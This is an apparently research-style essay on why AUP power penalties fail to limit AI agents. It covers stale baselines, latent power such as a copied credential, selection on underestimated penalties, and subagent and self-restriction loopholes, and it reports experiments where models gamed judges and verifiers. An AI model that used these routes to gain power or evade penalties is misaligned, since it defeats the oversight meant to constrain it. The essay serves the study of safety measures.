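The stepwise baseline has a similar problem on a smaller scale. An agent can wait for nine steps in a gridworld without consequence, but when a warehouse robot does the same, somebody comes to see what is wrong and may restart it or switch it off. Both rollouts end in idleness, so much of this effect cancels unless the action changes how people interpret the idleness. Suppose a parked robot that stops responding has a 10% chance of being switched off, and a robot that freezes with a pallet in the air has a 60% chance. Lifting the pallet then changes attainable utility by 0.5 in the units of the three-square example, although the real robot would have put the pallet down a moment later.

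Chance events can produce false penalties even if the model predicts their probabilities correctly. Suppose that an auxiliary goal will be worth 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. If the program compares one simulated future with the action and one without it, the values differ half the time, so a harmless action gets an average penalty of 0.5. If the program instead averages the values over many futures on each side before subtracting, the penalty approaches 0 as the number of futures grows. With 100 futures on each side, it still averages about 0.06.

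Armstrong and Levinstein favor comparing probabilities for this reason. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter, who then decides a very close election. The effect is enormous, but nobody could have foreseen its direction, so it shouldn't count as high impact. Lindner and colleagues recommend the same approach for chaotic environments but knew of no concrete method that implemented it. They also observe that better prediction can worsen the problem, because an agent with a powerful physics engine can trace more consequences of every ordinary movement. Unless the penalty separates the consequences that matter from the rest, it will favor doing nothing.

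### Imagining an action that the agent won't take

A deeper difficulty arises when the agent is part of the world it models and can predict its own behavior. The usual way to calculate what would follow from doing nothing is conditional probability:

P(outcome | no-op) = P(outcome and no-op) / P(no-op)

If the agent is certain it will act, P(no-op) is zero and the formula divides zero by zero. The unstable gas avoids this by keeping the probability of failure above zero.

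*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of their environment, shows that the difficulty goes beyond an undefined fraction. Its main example is a choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. The agent knows its own program, which searches for proofs about what each choice would yield and then picks the better one. Suppose it proves the statement "If I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0." It then takes the five, which makes the claim about the ten true, because a conditional with a false first half is always true. So a proof of the statement would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, if one can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true, then the statement is provable. With enough time to search, the agent finds the proof and takes the five.

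*Embedded Agency* calls such beliefs spurious counterfactuals. They can persist indefinitely, because an agent that never takes the ten never learns what it would get. Adding a little uncertainty doesn't reliably help. An agent that almost always goes left might reason that only a cosmic ray in its circuits could make it go right, and that a damaged agent would come to harm. Its forecast for going right would then be well defined but absurd.

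The same reasoning could distort the baseline of a power penalty. An agent that always works might conclude that it would do nothing only if it had broken down, and that people would then switch it off. The value of doing nothing would fall to zero, and every useful action would look like a large gain in power. If the imagined breakdown also destroyed nearby equipment, the agent could wreck that equipment without increasing its penalty.

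Current AUP agents avoid the logical version of the problem because their Q-tables and simulators accept any state and action as inputs, regardless of what the policy will choose. *Embedded Agency* would call this design dualistic, since it treats the agent as separate from its environment. A learned model can still have a statistical version of the problem. If a robot's records contain long pauses only from days when its battery was dead, a model trained on them may learn that the robot is helpless after pausing.

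Designers can collect better data by making the agent pause at random moments that it can't predict, so that pauses no longer coincide with faults. (The agent can also influence which data it collects, which raises separate problems.) But short random pauses don't show how people react when a robot stops working altogether, which is the reaction that belongs in a long rollout of doing nothing. People may ignore a robot that pauses for one step at random and react quite differently to one that stops altogether. *Embedded Agency* illustrates this limit of random trials with an employer hiring a security guard. If the employer can judge character, they may overlook a single random theft but would never hire somebody with a policy of stealing.

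## Power that the agent's world model leaves out

The model that predicts an agent's baseline may also omit things that the agent itself could do. Latent power is real power that the agent's world model does not represent. A penalty computed from that model can't measure latent power, so an agent may gain a great deal of it without losing any reward.

### Missing routes, unpredicted consequences and coarse descriptions

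A software agent that maintains a company's website may have permission to start new servers, even though its model contains no such action. Attainable utility is a maximum over policies, and removing policies cannot raise a maximum. If a model omits some actions but is otherwise correct, the power computed from it will therefore be correct or too low. The measured change in power can still be too large or too small. For example, if a robot's model omits a building's side door, getting the key to the front door looks like a large gain, although the robot could already get in through the side door.

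In other cases the model includes an action but predicts the wrong result. The agent may know how to install an update without knowing that it will give the agent's account administrator rights. The agent then estimates the value of doing nothing correctly but underestimates the value of installing the update, so the difference between the two estimates leaves out the gain from administrator rights.

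The model's description of the world may also be too coarse, as with the encoder that left out keys. If the description records only "folder copied", a folder that contains a working password looks the same as one that doesn't. More experience can add a missing route or correct a wrong prediction, but it can't teach the model a difference that its description can't represent, so the resulting differences in outcome will appear random. Suppose one folder in ten contains a password, and having the password raises attainable utility by 0.9. At best, the model will learn the average, and the penalty for copying any folder will be 0.09. That is too high for folders without a password and a tenth of the correct penalty for folders with one.

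### A credential that the agent can't use yet

An agent can fill gaps in its world model after it has acted. Suppose the agent is moving the website to a new server. On its last day of access to the old server, it copies a folder of settings, which will save time later and is worth 0.1 in task reward. One file in the folder contains a credential, a string of characters that gives access to the company's cloud account. The agent's model treats the string as meaningless text. At step 60, a colleague sends the agent a manual that explains what such strings do.

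On a scale from 0 to 1, the agent's average attainable utility is 0.95 with the cloud account and 0.05 without it. Real power here means realized power, which includes what the agent would learn while pursuing a goal. An agent pursuing any of the auxiliary goals would also receive the manual and could then use its copy of the credential. The table ignores discounting.

| Step | Real power after acting | Real power after doing nothing | Real change | Measured change |
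|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the agent copies the folder | 0.95 | 0.05 | **0.9** | 0.05 − 0.05 = **0** |
| 2 to 59: it does other work | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 − 0.05 = 0 |
| 60: the manual arrives | No choice to make | | | |
| 61: it logs in to the cloud account | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 − 0.95 = 0 |

With a correct model and λ = 1, copying the folder would have scored 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and the agent would not have copied it. With the faulty model, copying scores 0.1. Once the manual has arrived, the agent's measured power is 0.95 whether it logs in or waits, because it can always log in at the next step. The stepwise comparison therefore gives no penalty for logging in, and the gain of 0.9 is never penalized.

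Measured power jumped because of an observation, not an action. Turner (posting as TurnTrout) had noted that an agent sees its power grow only when something surprises it. Each stepwise comparison begins after the latest surprise, so it never includes the growth.

The penalty then discourages the agent from giving up the credential. Deleting the copy would lower measured power from 0.95 to 0.05, and AUP penalizes losses as well as gains, so the agent would receive a penalty of 0.9. It would receive the same penalty for telling the company to cancel the credential, even though it received none for acquiring this power.

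Naiff and Goel call the general problem "model splintering", a term they take from Stuart Armstrong. As an agent learns more, its measure of impact may stop matching what people consider impactful. They note that human judgments of impact can also change, as when someone who loses their religious faith stops considering private blasphemy important. The credential is the reverse case, since an act that seemed trivial later turns out to be important. Naiff and Goel propose testing impact measures in toy worlds where the agent's model is imperfect and improves over time, but they report no such tests.

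### Charging for the gain afterwards

One fix is to recompute the penalty for step 1 when the model improves. This could work during training, where the program can store the old step and replay it with the corrected penalty, so that the agent learns to leave such folders alone. In deployment, the agent has already copied the folder by the time the model improves. If the corrected penalty applies whatever the agent does next, it doesn't affect which action is best.

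Turner's 2018 version of AUP suggests a way to make the charge affect what the agent does. It carried past penalties forward and applied them to every plan except doing nothing. With λ = 2, as in the paint example, a recomputed penalty of 0.9 becomes a charge of 1.8. No plan can earn more than 1, so the agent would do nothing until the accounting period ended. It would still have the credential, though it wouldn't use it during that time.

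Recomputing also requires more computation. If the model changes at every step and the program reviews the agent's whole history each time, 1,000 steps require 500,500 comparisons instead of 1,000. Recomputing also discourages learning, because the agent receives the penalty when it reads the manual, and an agent that noticed this would do better by not reading manuals.

The other obvious repair is to compare the agent's power with an earlier level, but the result depends on which model supplies that level.

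| Comparison after the manual arrives | Reference value | Charge for keeping the credential | Charge after deleting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise | 0.95 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Starting level, as recorded at the time | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Starting level, recomputed with the new model | 0.95 | 0 | 0.9 |
| World in which the agent never acted, under the new model | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0 |

Recomputing the starting level with the new model doesn't help, because the agent could already have copied the credential at the start. The new model represents what the credential does, so the recomputed level includes that opportunity as power the agent already had.

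Measuring power against the recorded level gives the agent a reason to delete its copy, but it compares estimates from two different models. Value estimates that start too low rise during training, and the penalty would count this rise as a gain in power even though the agent could do nothing new. The agent would also be penalized whenever its operators gave it a better tool.

The inaction baseline gives the right answer here if the new model computes it, but it still requires a long forecast and still gives the agent a reason to undo useful work. It would be easier for the company to cancel all credentials on the old server when the server closes. That returns the agent's real power to 0.05, whatever the agent later reads.

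### Is an ignorant agent a harmless one?

In 2018, Turner conjectured that an agent with a poor model could do little unless it started near the means to have a large impact. If that is true, these gaps matter less. Turner also expected AUP to be less robust in less intelligent agents, because they would probably miss the deep connections between their abilities to achieve different goals, but thought it would become fully robust sometime before agents reached human level.

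In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues had teams of simulated agents play hide-and-seek in an arena with movable boxes and ramps. The agents learned with PPO and did not plan with an explicit world model. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in. After roughly 110 million episodes, the hiders began to lock the ramps at the edge of the arena. Baker and colleagues had believed this would be the last stage, but by 380 million episodes the seekers had learned to drag a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and "surf" it to the shelter. This works because an agent can push itself along even when it isn't touching the ground, and a box it is holding moves with it.

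Seekers could have surfed from the first episode. During the roughly 270 million episodes between the two discoveries, a value estimate based on actual play would have missed much of the power that a loose box gave a seeker, so locking the ramps would have looked like a more complete defense than it was.

An even simpler learner found a flaw in the Atari game Qbert. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, used an evolution strategy, which makes random changes to a network, plays a game with each variant and combines the best performers. The strategy learns neither a world model nor a value function. One resulting policy finished the first level and then jumped about seemingly at random. The game did not advance, and the score rose to nearly a million points, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain. The policy ended with a low score in 22 of its 30 evaluation runs.

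In both cases the designers had put the means within the agent's reach, so neither refutes Turner's conjecture. But both show that an agent can find an exploit without understanding it, because trial and error over millions of games can replace prediction. The conjecture is plausible for an agent that only plans with a poor model and gets one attempt. For a trained policy, how often it can try without losing much and how easily it can reach the means matter more than the quality of the model. A software agent can often retry a failed command with little loss, and it may come across credentials in the files it edits.

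The hide-and-seek experiment offers some support for Turner's view of weaker agents. Baker and colleagues also tested their agents on new tasks, such as navigation and construction. Practice at hide-and-seek helped on several of these tasks, but not drastically, and the team concluded that the learned skills were entangled and hard to adapt. A power penalty depends on the agent's value estimates for other goals, and those estimates can therefore hardly reflect a skill that makes the agent dangerous at the one task it has practiced.

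### Can language models predict what they can do?

Turner's more hopeful claim is that capable agents will recognize their own abilities. This is easier to test on language models, because a researcher can ask a model for the probability that it will succeed at a task and then check whether it does.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, first asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although successive Claude models did improve.

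In a second experiment, a model received nine job offers in a row in each of 512 trials. Each job paid $1 for success and deducted $1 for failure. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to decline about half the time, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behavior and earned almost nothing. Even after repeated failures, every model kept predicting a success rate above 50%. The models chose sensibly given their own estimates, so their mistakes came from the estimates.

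The third experiment used 499 longer software tasks and asked the models for a new estimate after each tool call. Only one of the ten models, GPT-4o, became substantially less overconfident as it worked. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar study on 100 harder software tasks. One copy of a model did the work, and another copy estimated the chance of success, either before the work began or after reading the finished code. The last two columns of the table show how well the estimates separated successes from failures, measured as the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Random estimates would score 0.5.

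| Model | Actual success | Average estimate after the work | Separation, before the work | Separation, after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The models did slightly better before seeing the code than after, but with 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance. Asking the second copy to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence without removing it.

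Constant overconfidence harms a power penalty less than poor separation does, because a constant error cancels in the subtraction. But overconfidence is a problem when estimates are close to 100%. Gemini's estimates before the work averaged 99%. A new tool or password can raise a 99% estimate by at most one percentage point, even if it raises the real chance of success from 22% to 80%.

The closest thing to latent power in these data is a task that the agent could do but expected to fail. Kaddour and colleagues found that 11% of the estimates for successful runs were below 30%, while 62% of those for failed runs were 70% or higher, so underestimation was the rarer error. But both studies used tasks that somebody had already written down. A model might judge those well and still never consider what a string in a settings file would let it do.

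### What a capable agent's model must contain

A series of theorems establishes what an agent must have learned if it performs well. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) showed that an agent that can pursue a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned how its environment works. They proved this by showing how to extract that knowledge from the agent by giving it carefully chosen goals and observing its first action.

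Suppose a tester wants to know how often pulling a lever opens a door. The tester has the agent choose between two buttons. If it presses the left one, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times in n pulls. If it presses the right one, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. A competent agent picks the button that is more likely to lead to success. The tester repeats the question with different values of k until the choice switches. If it switches near k = 30 with n = 100, the probability that a pull opens the door is about 30%. This method works even if the agent says nothing about levers and has no component that its designers would call a world model.

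For a transition with true probability P, the extracted estimate satisfies:

error ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ is the largest fraction by which its success rate falls short of the best possible. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.075 for an event that happens half the time. For an event with a 1% probability, the bound is 0.015, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and still stay within the bound. With the same δ, the bound for this event falls below 1% only when the agent can handle goals of more than about 220 steps. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent with only immediate goals needs no such model.

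They tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The extracted model was still accurate on average, and it became more accurate as the agents mastered longer goals.

This supports Turner's expectation that gaps shrink as agents become more general, but the penalty may not improve at the same rate. The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the knowledge, and Richens and colleagues stress that it doesn't show how the agent uses that knowledge. AUP computes its penalty from separate auxiliary Q-values. For example, the seekers' policy came to include box surfing, but a value function trained separately for another goal might not account for it.

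The original theorem also assumes that the agent sees the complete state of the world, which rules out the coarse descriptions that hide a credential. Two later papers drop this assumption and seem to disagree about the result. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves that a tester can recover the true transition probabilities, even from an agent that acts partly at random. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) argues that good performance does not in general reveal these probabilities, because different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations.

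The difference comes from the goals. In Cifuentes's proof, goals refer to the true state, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes acknowledges that if the goals referred only to observations, the agent could perform perfectly without knowing the underlying world. Nayebi works with predictions about observations and proves a weaker result, that the agent's memory must separate situations that call for clearly different predictions on the tests it faces. Nayebi adds that no theorem can guarantee that an agent distinguishes states its goals never test. An agent whose goals all concern the website can therefore excel at its job without knowing what the credential opens.

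Nayebi's results also limit how well an agent can correct old penalties by recomputing them with a new model. Even a perfect model of what each action leads to doesn't determine what would have happened on a particular past occasion if the agent had acted differently. The agent can use the new model to calculate the average result of leaving the folder behind, but not to establish whether this colleague would still have sent this manual.

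Extracting a model from the policy could expose some latent power. If the extracted model includes a route that the penalty's own estimator lacks, the penalty is too low wherever that route matters. However, the number of questions the method requires grows with the square of the number of states. At n = 50, the small test environment would need about 100,000 questions, and one with a billion states would need more than 10²⁰. The tester must also be able to give the agent arbitrary goals. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that are not told which task or environment they face. Such an agent must store what it knows about its world in its memory of past events, so a tester would have to examine that memory instead of changing the goal.

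Neither method would find the credential's use before the manual arrives at step 60, because neither the agent's policy nor its memory contains that use. Only someone who knows what the credential opens could include its use in the estimate.

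## How optimization exploits errors in measured power

The agent that copied the credential escaped the penalty by accident. Its goal was to get the settings, and the credential happened to be in the same folder. An agent that compares many plans will benefit from errors in the penalty estimate more often than by chance, because it picks the plan with the highest reward minus estimated penalty. A plan can win because its real penalty is low or because the estimate is too low. The agent doesn't have to know about the error or intend to avoid the penalty.

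### The selection effect

Suppose that several plans earn the same reward and that each has a real penalty of 2, with λ already included. The estimator is right on average, but each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Since the rewards are equal, the agent picks the plan with the lowest estimated penalty. Among N plans, that estimate averages

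2 − 0.5 · m(N)

where m(N) is the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

Suppose also that each plan earns a reward of 1.5. Its real score is then 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so the agent should do nothing, which scores 0. It will act anyway if at least one plan has an estimated penalty below 1.5.

| Plans compared | Average estimated penalty of the chosen plan | Its real penalty | Chance that the agent acts |
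|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2 | 16% |
| 10 | 1.23 | 2 | 82% |
| 100 | 0.75 | 2 | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.38 | 2 | over 99.9% |

More search can also make the agent choose worse plans. If one safe plan earns the same reward as the dangerous plans but has a real penalty of only 1, the agent picks it about 66% of the time when comparing it with 10 dangerous plans. This falls to 32% with 100 dangerous plans and 12% with 1,000, although the estimator is equally accurate in all three cases.

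Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, a term that *Valuing Winners* (2026) credits to Smith and Winkler in 2006. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the version for costs from Jensen's inequality. The average of a minimum can't be higher than the minimum of the averages, so the lowest of several unbiased cost estimates is, on average, too low or at best exact. The errors don't have to be normally distributed or independent for this to hold.

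Noise raises the penalty of a typical harmless plan, which favors doing nothing. Selection works against this because the agent picks the plan that scores best, and the more plans it compares, the further that plan's estimated penalty falls below the average.

### What the numbers assume

Plans with identical real penalties are the worst case, because their estimates differ only in their errors. Suppose instead that the real penalties of 100 plans vary around 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and the estimation errors are the same size as before. The chosen plan then has an average estimated penalty of 2.20 and an average real penalty of 2.76. The estimate is still too low, but the real penalty is far below the average of 5 that the agent would get by picking at random.

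The errors also have to persist. If the estimator made a new random error every time, an agent that tried each plan repeatedly would average the errors out. But a neural network that is no longer learning makes the same error each time it sees the same input. Training a policy with PPO has a similar effect to selecting from a list of 1,000 plans, because the policy tries an enormous number of variations and becomes more likely to repeat those that scored well.

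Normal errors are a rough approximation. An AUP penalty is never negative, but normal errors would make at least one of 1,000 penalties negative about 3% of the time. They also make large mistakes very rare, so the gap between the estimated and the real penalty grows slowly with the number of plans, from 1.25 for 100 plans to 1.62 for 1,000.

Heavier tails, meaning a greater share of very large errors, can make the gap between true and estimated penalties grow much faster as the agent considers more plans. Suppose that every plan has a true penalty of 2, and that the estimator is exactly right about 99% of plans but gives the remaining 1% a penalty of zero. If the agent chooses the plan with the lowest estimated penalty, that estimate averages 1.81 among 10 plans, 0.73 among 100, and almost zero among 1,000. The standard deviation of these errors is only 0.2, and normal errors with the same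 standard deviation would still leave an estimated penalty of about 1.35 among 1,000 plans. A world model that omits what a credential does would produce heavy-tailed errors like these, with accurate penalties for most plans and no penalty for a few very dangerous ones. A low average error on a test set is therefore weak evidence that the penalty will be accurate for the chosen plan if the agent searches widely.

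Correlated errors weaken the selection effect. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.9, the gap among 1,000 plans shrinks from 1.62 to 0.51. Similar plans often share errors, so 1,000 slight variations on one plan may give the agent no more choice than a few different plans. But the shared part of the error shifts all the penalties together. If it lowers every estimate by 0.6, each plan's penalty appears to be about 1.4, and the agent acts for a reward of 1.5 even without selection.

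Designers could correct the average estimate for 1,000 plans by adding 1.62 to every penalty except the no-op's. In the example this would nearly always stop the agent from acting. It wouldn't change which plan the agent prefers, so it wouldn't help the agent find the safe one. *Valuing Winners* treats bias in the winner's estimated value and regret over the choice as separate problems, and shows that the best correction depends on which one the decision-maker cares about. A new estimate with independent errors would average 2 for the chosen plan, but only if the agent hadn't already used that estimate in its search. (Penalties based on the disagreement among several estimators are a more systematic form of caution.)

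### Loopholes that survive exact values

A perfect estimator would remove the selection effect, since it would make no errors to select. But an agent could still find plans that gain power without changing the values used to compute the penalty, because attainable utility for a chosen list of goals is only a proxy for power.

Turner described a device of this kind in 2020. The only auxiliary goal is survival, which gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent is switched on. Suppose this goal is worth 60 to an agent that does nothing, because people will probably switch it off at some point. Seizing control of a data center would raise the value to 95, a change of 35. So the agent also builds a machine that monitors its behavior. If the agent starts to pursue survival for its own sake, the machine will intervene and hold its expected total reward at 60.

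The change in attainable utility is now 60 − 60 = 0. With the machine in place, 60 is the most the agent could get by pursuing survival. But the agent pursues its task instead, so the machine never intervenes and the agent can use a data center. Every Q-value in this example is correct, so more training data wouldn't help.

The agent would still have to avoid a penalty while building the machine, because a half-finished machine gives no protection. The order of the steps also matters.

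### Subagents and self-restriction

Stuart Armstrong generalized the problem in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. A robot in a gridworld earns its task reward by reaching a blue button. The only auxiliary goal gives a reward the first time any robot steps on a red button. The robot can build a second robot, or subagent, from nearby parts. It programs the subagent to do nothing for two turns and then do whatever serves the task.

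Under the stepwise inaction baseline, activating the subagent incurs no penalty. If the red button is close, the robot can press it fastest by walking there itself, and a subagent that stands still for two turns can neither help nor get in the way, so the robot's attainable utility is the same with or without it. Afterwards the robot does nothing, which by definition has a penalty of zero, and the subagent is free to act.

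Simulating longer futures doesn't necessarily close the loophole. The robot can program the subagent to preserve the robot's attainable utility as long as the robot follows the policy used in the rollouts, and to act freely once the robot does anything else. This fails if the robot does exactly what the rollouts simulate. For example, if the rollouts simulate inaction and the robot is also inactive in reality, the subagent can't tell the simulation from reality, so it must keep to the restriction.

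Armstrong gives a construction for any number of auxiliary goals in *In theory*. It assumes that the robot can build the subagent in a single action, and that the subagent can see the robot's policy and take itself apart. If the robot switches to pursuing an auxiliary goal on the next turn, the subagent dismantles itself. Otherwise it follows its own program. For every auxiliary goal i, this gives

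Q_i(s, build the subagent) = Q_i(s,∅)

The left-hand side assumes that the robot pursues goal i after building the subagent. The subagent then dismantles itself, leaving the robot where it would have been if it had done nothing. Adding auxiliary goals doesn't help, because the difference is zero for each one. The subagent doesn't need to dismantle itself, as long as it can help or hinder the robot by the right amount.

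The argument's weakest assumption, as Armstrong acknowledges, is that the robot can build the subagent in one action. In practice, construction takes many steps, each with its own penalty. The robot would have to settle the subagent's policy before building it, because a nearly finished subagent that the robot could still program to press the red button would raise the robot's attainable utility.

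The ordinary inaction baseline, which compares the present with a world in which the agent never acted, offers more protection. Doing nothing no longer guarantees a zero penalty, so the robot's attainable utility has to stay near its original level even after the subagent starts work. But the formula measures only what the robot could achieve if it changed goals, not what the subagent could achieve, so the subagent can still walk past the red button, which the robot couldn't do without a penalty. This loophole works only if the robot gives up some control over the subagent. If the robot could shout "Go south!" and the subagent would obey, the subagent's position would count toward the robot's attainable utility. In Armstrong's analysis, a limit on the ability to change something becomes a weaker limit on actually changing it.

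The robot can get a similar result without a subagent. The penalty depends on what the robot could do later, so the robot can change the penalty by restricting its own future actions. Suppose the robot starts eight squares from the red button and γ = 0.9. Its attainable utility for pressing the button is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. The short route to the blue button passes one square from the red one, where the attainable utility is 0.9. If the penalty counts only gains relative to the starting level, it reaches 0.47 there. If the robot first disables its own steering so that it can no longer turn toward the red button, it can take the short route without a penalty.

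AUP penalizes losses of ability as well as gains, so the robot would need a restriction that keeps its ability constant. On the square next to the red button, a steering lock that takes seven turns to open would work, because opening it and then stepping onto the button would take eight turns, the same as at the start. The delay would have to be shorter at squares farther away. With a long list of auxiliary goals, the robot would have to satisfy many such conditions at once. Armstrong answers that an intelligent agent also has many more actions available, and that it only needs to reduce its penalty, not bring it to zero.

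Such an agent does have less power over the red button, so the measurement is accurate. But the designers chose the red button as a stand-in for abilities in general, and the restriction removes only that one ability while leaving the robot free to pursue its task.

### The task reward as the auxiliary goal

Turner replied that the penalty should measure the agent's attainable utility for its own task reward R instead of a stand-in, because an agent seeks power to help with its task. A device that prevented this value from rising would also prevent the agent from getting better at its task.

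The agent doesn't maximize R itself, though. It maximizes R minus the penalty, and one could worry that its ability to do that might grow while its ability to earn R stayed constant. Turner's answer is an inequality. Let V_R(s) be the highest expected total of the task reward from state s, and V_AUP(s) the highest expected total after penalties. Since a penalty can only reduce the reward,

V_R(s) ≥ V_AUP(s)

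for every state s. If the penalty prevents V_R from growing much, V_AUP can't grow past it either.

The simple substitution has a flaw, because Q_R(s,a) includes the reward for the current step, and the agent would be penalized for ordinary success. Turner therefore compared only the expected values of the next states. He also counted only increases, since an agent should be free to use up an opportunity or to work less effectively than it could. Finally, he divided the result by V_R(s) − Q_R(s,∅), the amount that the agent loses by doing nothing for one step:

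penalty = λ · max(expected V_R after a − expected V_R after ∅, 0) / (V_R(s) − Q_R(s,∅))

This scaling addresses the case where an agent could disable its off-switch now or a moment later. The absolute difference may be tiny, but the agent also loses very little by waiting, so the ratio can remain large. If doing nothing is optimal, the denominator is zero and the agent does nothing.

In Correction, the level with the off-switch, the new penalty protected the switch unless λ was 0.125 or lower. The original one-step penalty needed a λ above 1, which left the agent no reason to finish the level. The new penalty doesn't penalize the agent for reaching the goal. This is encouraging, but Correction is a tiny level where the agent can't build anything.

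The inequality also does not prevent V_AUP from rising while V_R stays the same. Suppose that V_R is 10 and V_AUP is 4, because future penalties would subtract 6. If the agent finds a way to avoid those penalties, V_AUP can rise to 10. Turner noted this possibility but did not think it a major problem.

A subagent could exploit this gap. Suppose the robot needs ten turns to build a subagent that will then pursue R. If the robot finishes on turn 10, the subagent is programmed to hold the robot back for turn 11 and start work on turn 12. If the robot pauses once and finishes on turn 11, the subagent starts work immediately, also on turn 12. Building and pausing therefore lead to the same expected task reward, so no step of the construction incurs a penalty. Once the subagent is running, the robot can do nothing forever without penalty. A LessWrong user named Ofer first raised the timing problem,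 and Armstrong put it to Turner in private correspondence.

Turner basically agreed with Armstrong that an agent able to add arbitrary restrictions to its future actions can undermine AUP, and he left the objection unanswered. He suspected that the cause was a fixable flaw in how the method defines inaction, since earlier objections had turned out to be fixable. But he conceded that none of the other improvements had solved this problem, which was some evidence that it was harder.

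These arguments concern an ideal planner that finds the best policy for any formula it is given. Turner has since rejected the idea that a reward function specifies a trained agent's goals, and now describes rewards as reinforcing whatever produced the behavior. On that view, an agent would learn the subagent trick only if it came across something similar in training and received more reward for it. Building a subagent is hard to discover that way because it takes many steps and is rewarded only at the end. An ordinary action with an underestimated penalty is much easier to find, so the selection effect is probably the more immediate concern for systems trained by trial and error. An agent that plans explicitly over many steps would be closer to Armstrong's robot.

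### Evidence from learned judges

No published experiment appears to have measured how much an agent exploits errors in a power penalty. The nearest evidence comes from language models trained against other imperfect scores. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models to solve grade-school mathematics problems. In some runs, a fixed rule checked the answer and its format. In others, a small language model judge saw the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5.

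The table shows the share of test problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved. A KL penalty discourages a model from moving far from its starting behavior. Gradient regularization steers training away from parameter values where a small change would sharply alter the reward.

| Training | Accuracy with the fixed rule | Accuracy with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Without regularization | 72.9% | 1.9% |
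| With a KL penalty | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| With gradient regularization | 75.7% | 67.8% |

The same kind of training nearly doubled accuracy with the rule and almost destroyed it with the judge, so the result depended heavily on how answers were scored. In a smaller model, Ackermann and colleagues saw the judge's scores rise after real accuracy had peaked. That model had learned to fill its answers with extra brackets and made-up HTML tags, which caused the judge to misgrade them.

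A milder version of the problem appeared with a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two responses people (or in this case, another language model) would prefer. Optimizing against the learned score still helped, but less than it could have. A model with 3 billion parameters beat reference answers 26.3% of the time before reinforcement learning and 44.2% after it. A KL penalty raised this to 52.8%, and gradient regularization to 59.2%.

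Gradient regularization assumes that errors are often sharp. If two nearly identical responses get very different scores, and true quality changes smoothly, at least one of the scores is wrong. Ackermann and colleagues caution that their method could also favor a broad region in which the score is consistently wrong. Applied to power penalties, the method might therefore help against a Q-network that underestimates the penalty for one odd sequence of moves, but it does not protect against an encoder that omits keys, because the penalty is then too low for every plan that involves taking a key.

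### What the training record can't reveal

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) trained a language model to replace a string of digits according to given rules. The verifier, a program that accepts or rejects answers, was deliberately designed to check only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint in which only the last two digits were right, so the model could pass by copying it. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

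Their theory explains when this happens. Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of correct answers is p(1 − q), because this verifier accepts every correct answer. It falls when

p · (rate at which q grows) > (1 − q) · (rate at which p grows)

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.3, for example, raising p by one percentage point adds about 0.7 points of correct answers, while raising q by one point removes about 0.8. If both happen at once, the reward rises and correctness falls. In a simpler simulated problem, the outcome also depended on the share of accepted answers that were wrong at the start. Correctness rose throughout when that share was 10%, rose and then fell when it was 30%, and fell from the beginning when it was 50%.

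Moya and colleagues also proved that nobody can detect the wrong answers from the training record alone, however complete it is, because the record would be identical if every accepted answer were correct. For the same reason, no regularization method that uses only the policy and the verifier can guarantee fewer wrong answers without sacrificing correct ones. An outside auditor can provide the missing information. When an auditor checked whether each accepted answer was actually correct, and training used the results to correct the model, accuracy reached 97.2%. With a quarter of accepted answers audited, it reached 95.2%.

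The percentages are weak evidence of how often a power penalty would fail, because the researchers planted the shortcut and, before the reinforcement learning, trained the model on a mixture in which 30% of the examples used it. The argument about the record applies better to power penalties. If an agent's logs contain only estimated penalties, a low estimate looks the same whether the agent gained no power or the estimator missed the gain. Telling these cases apart requires checking at least some actions against what the agent could actually do afterwards.

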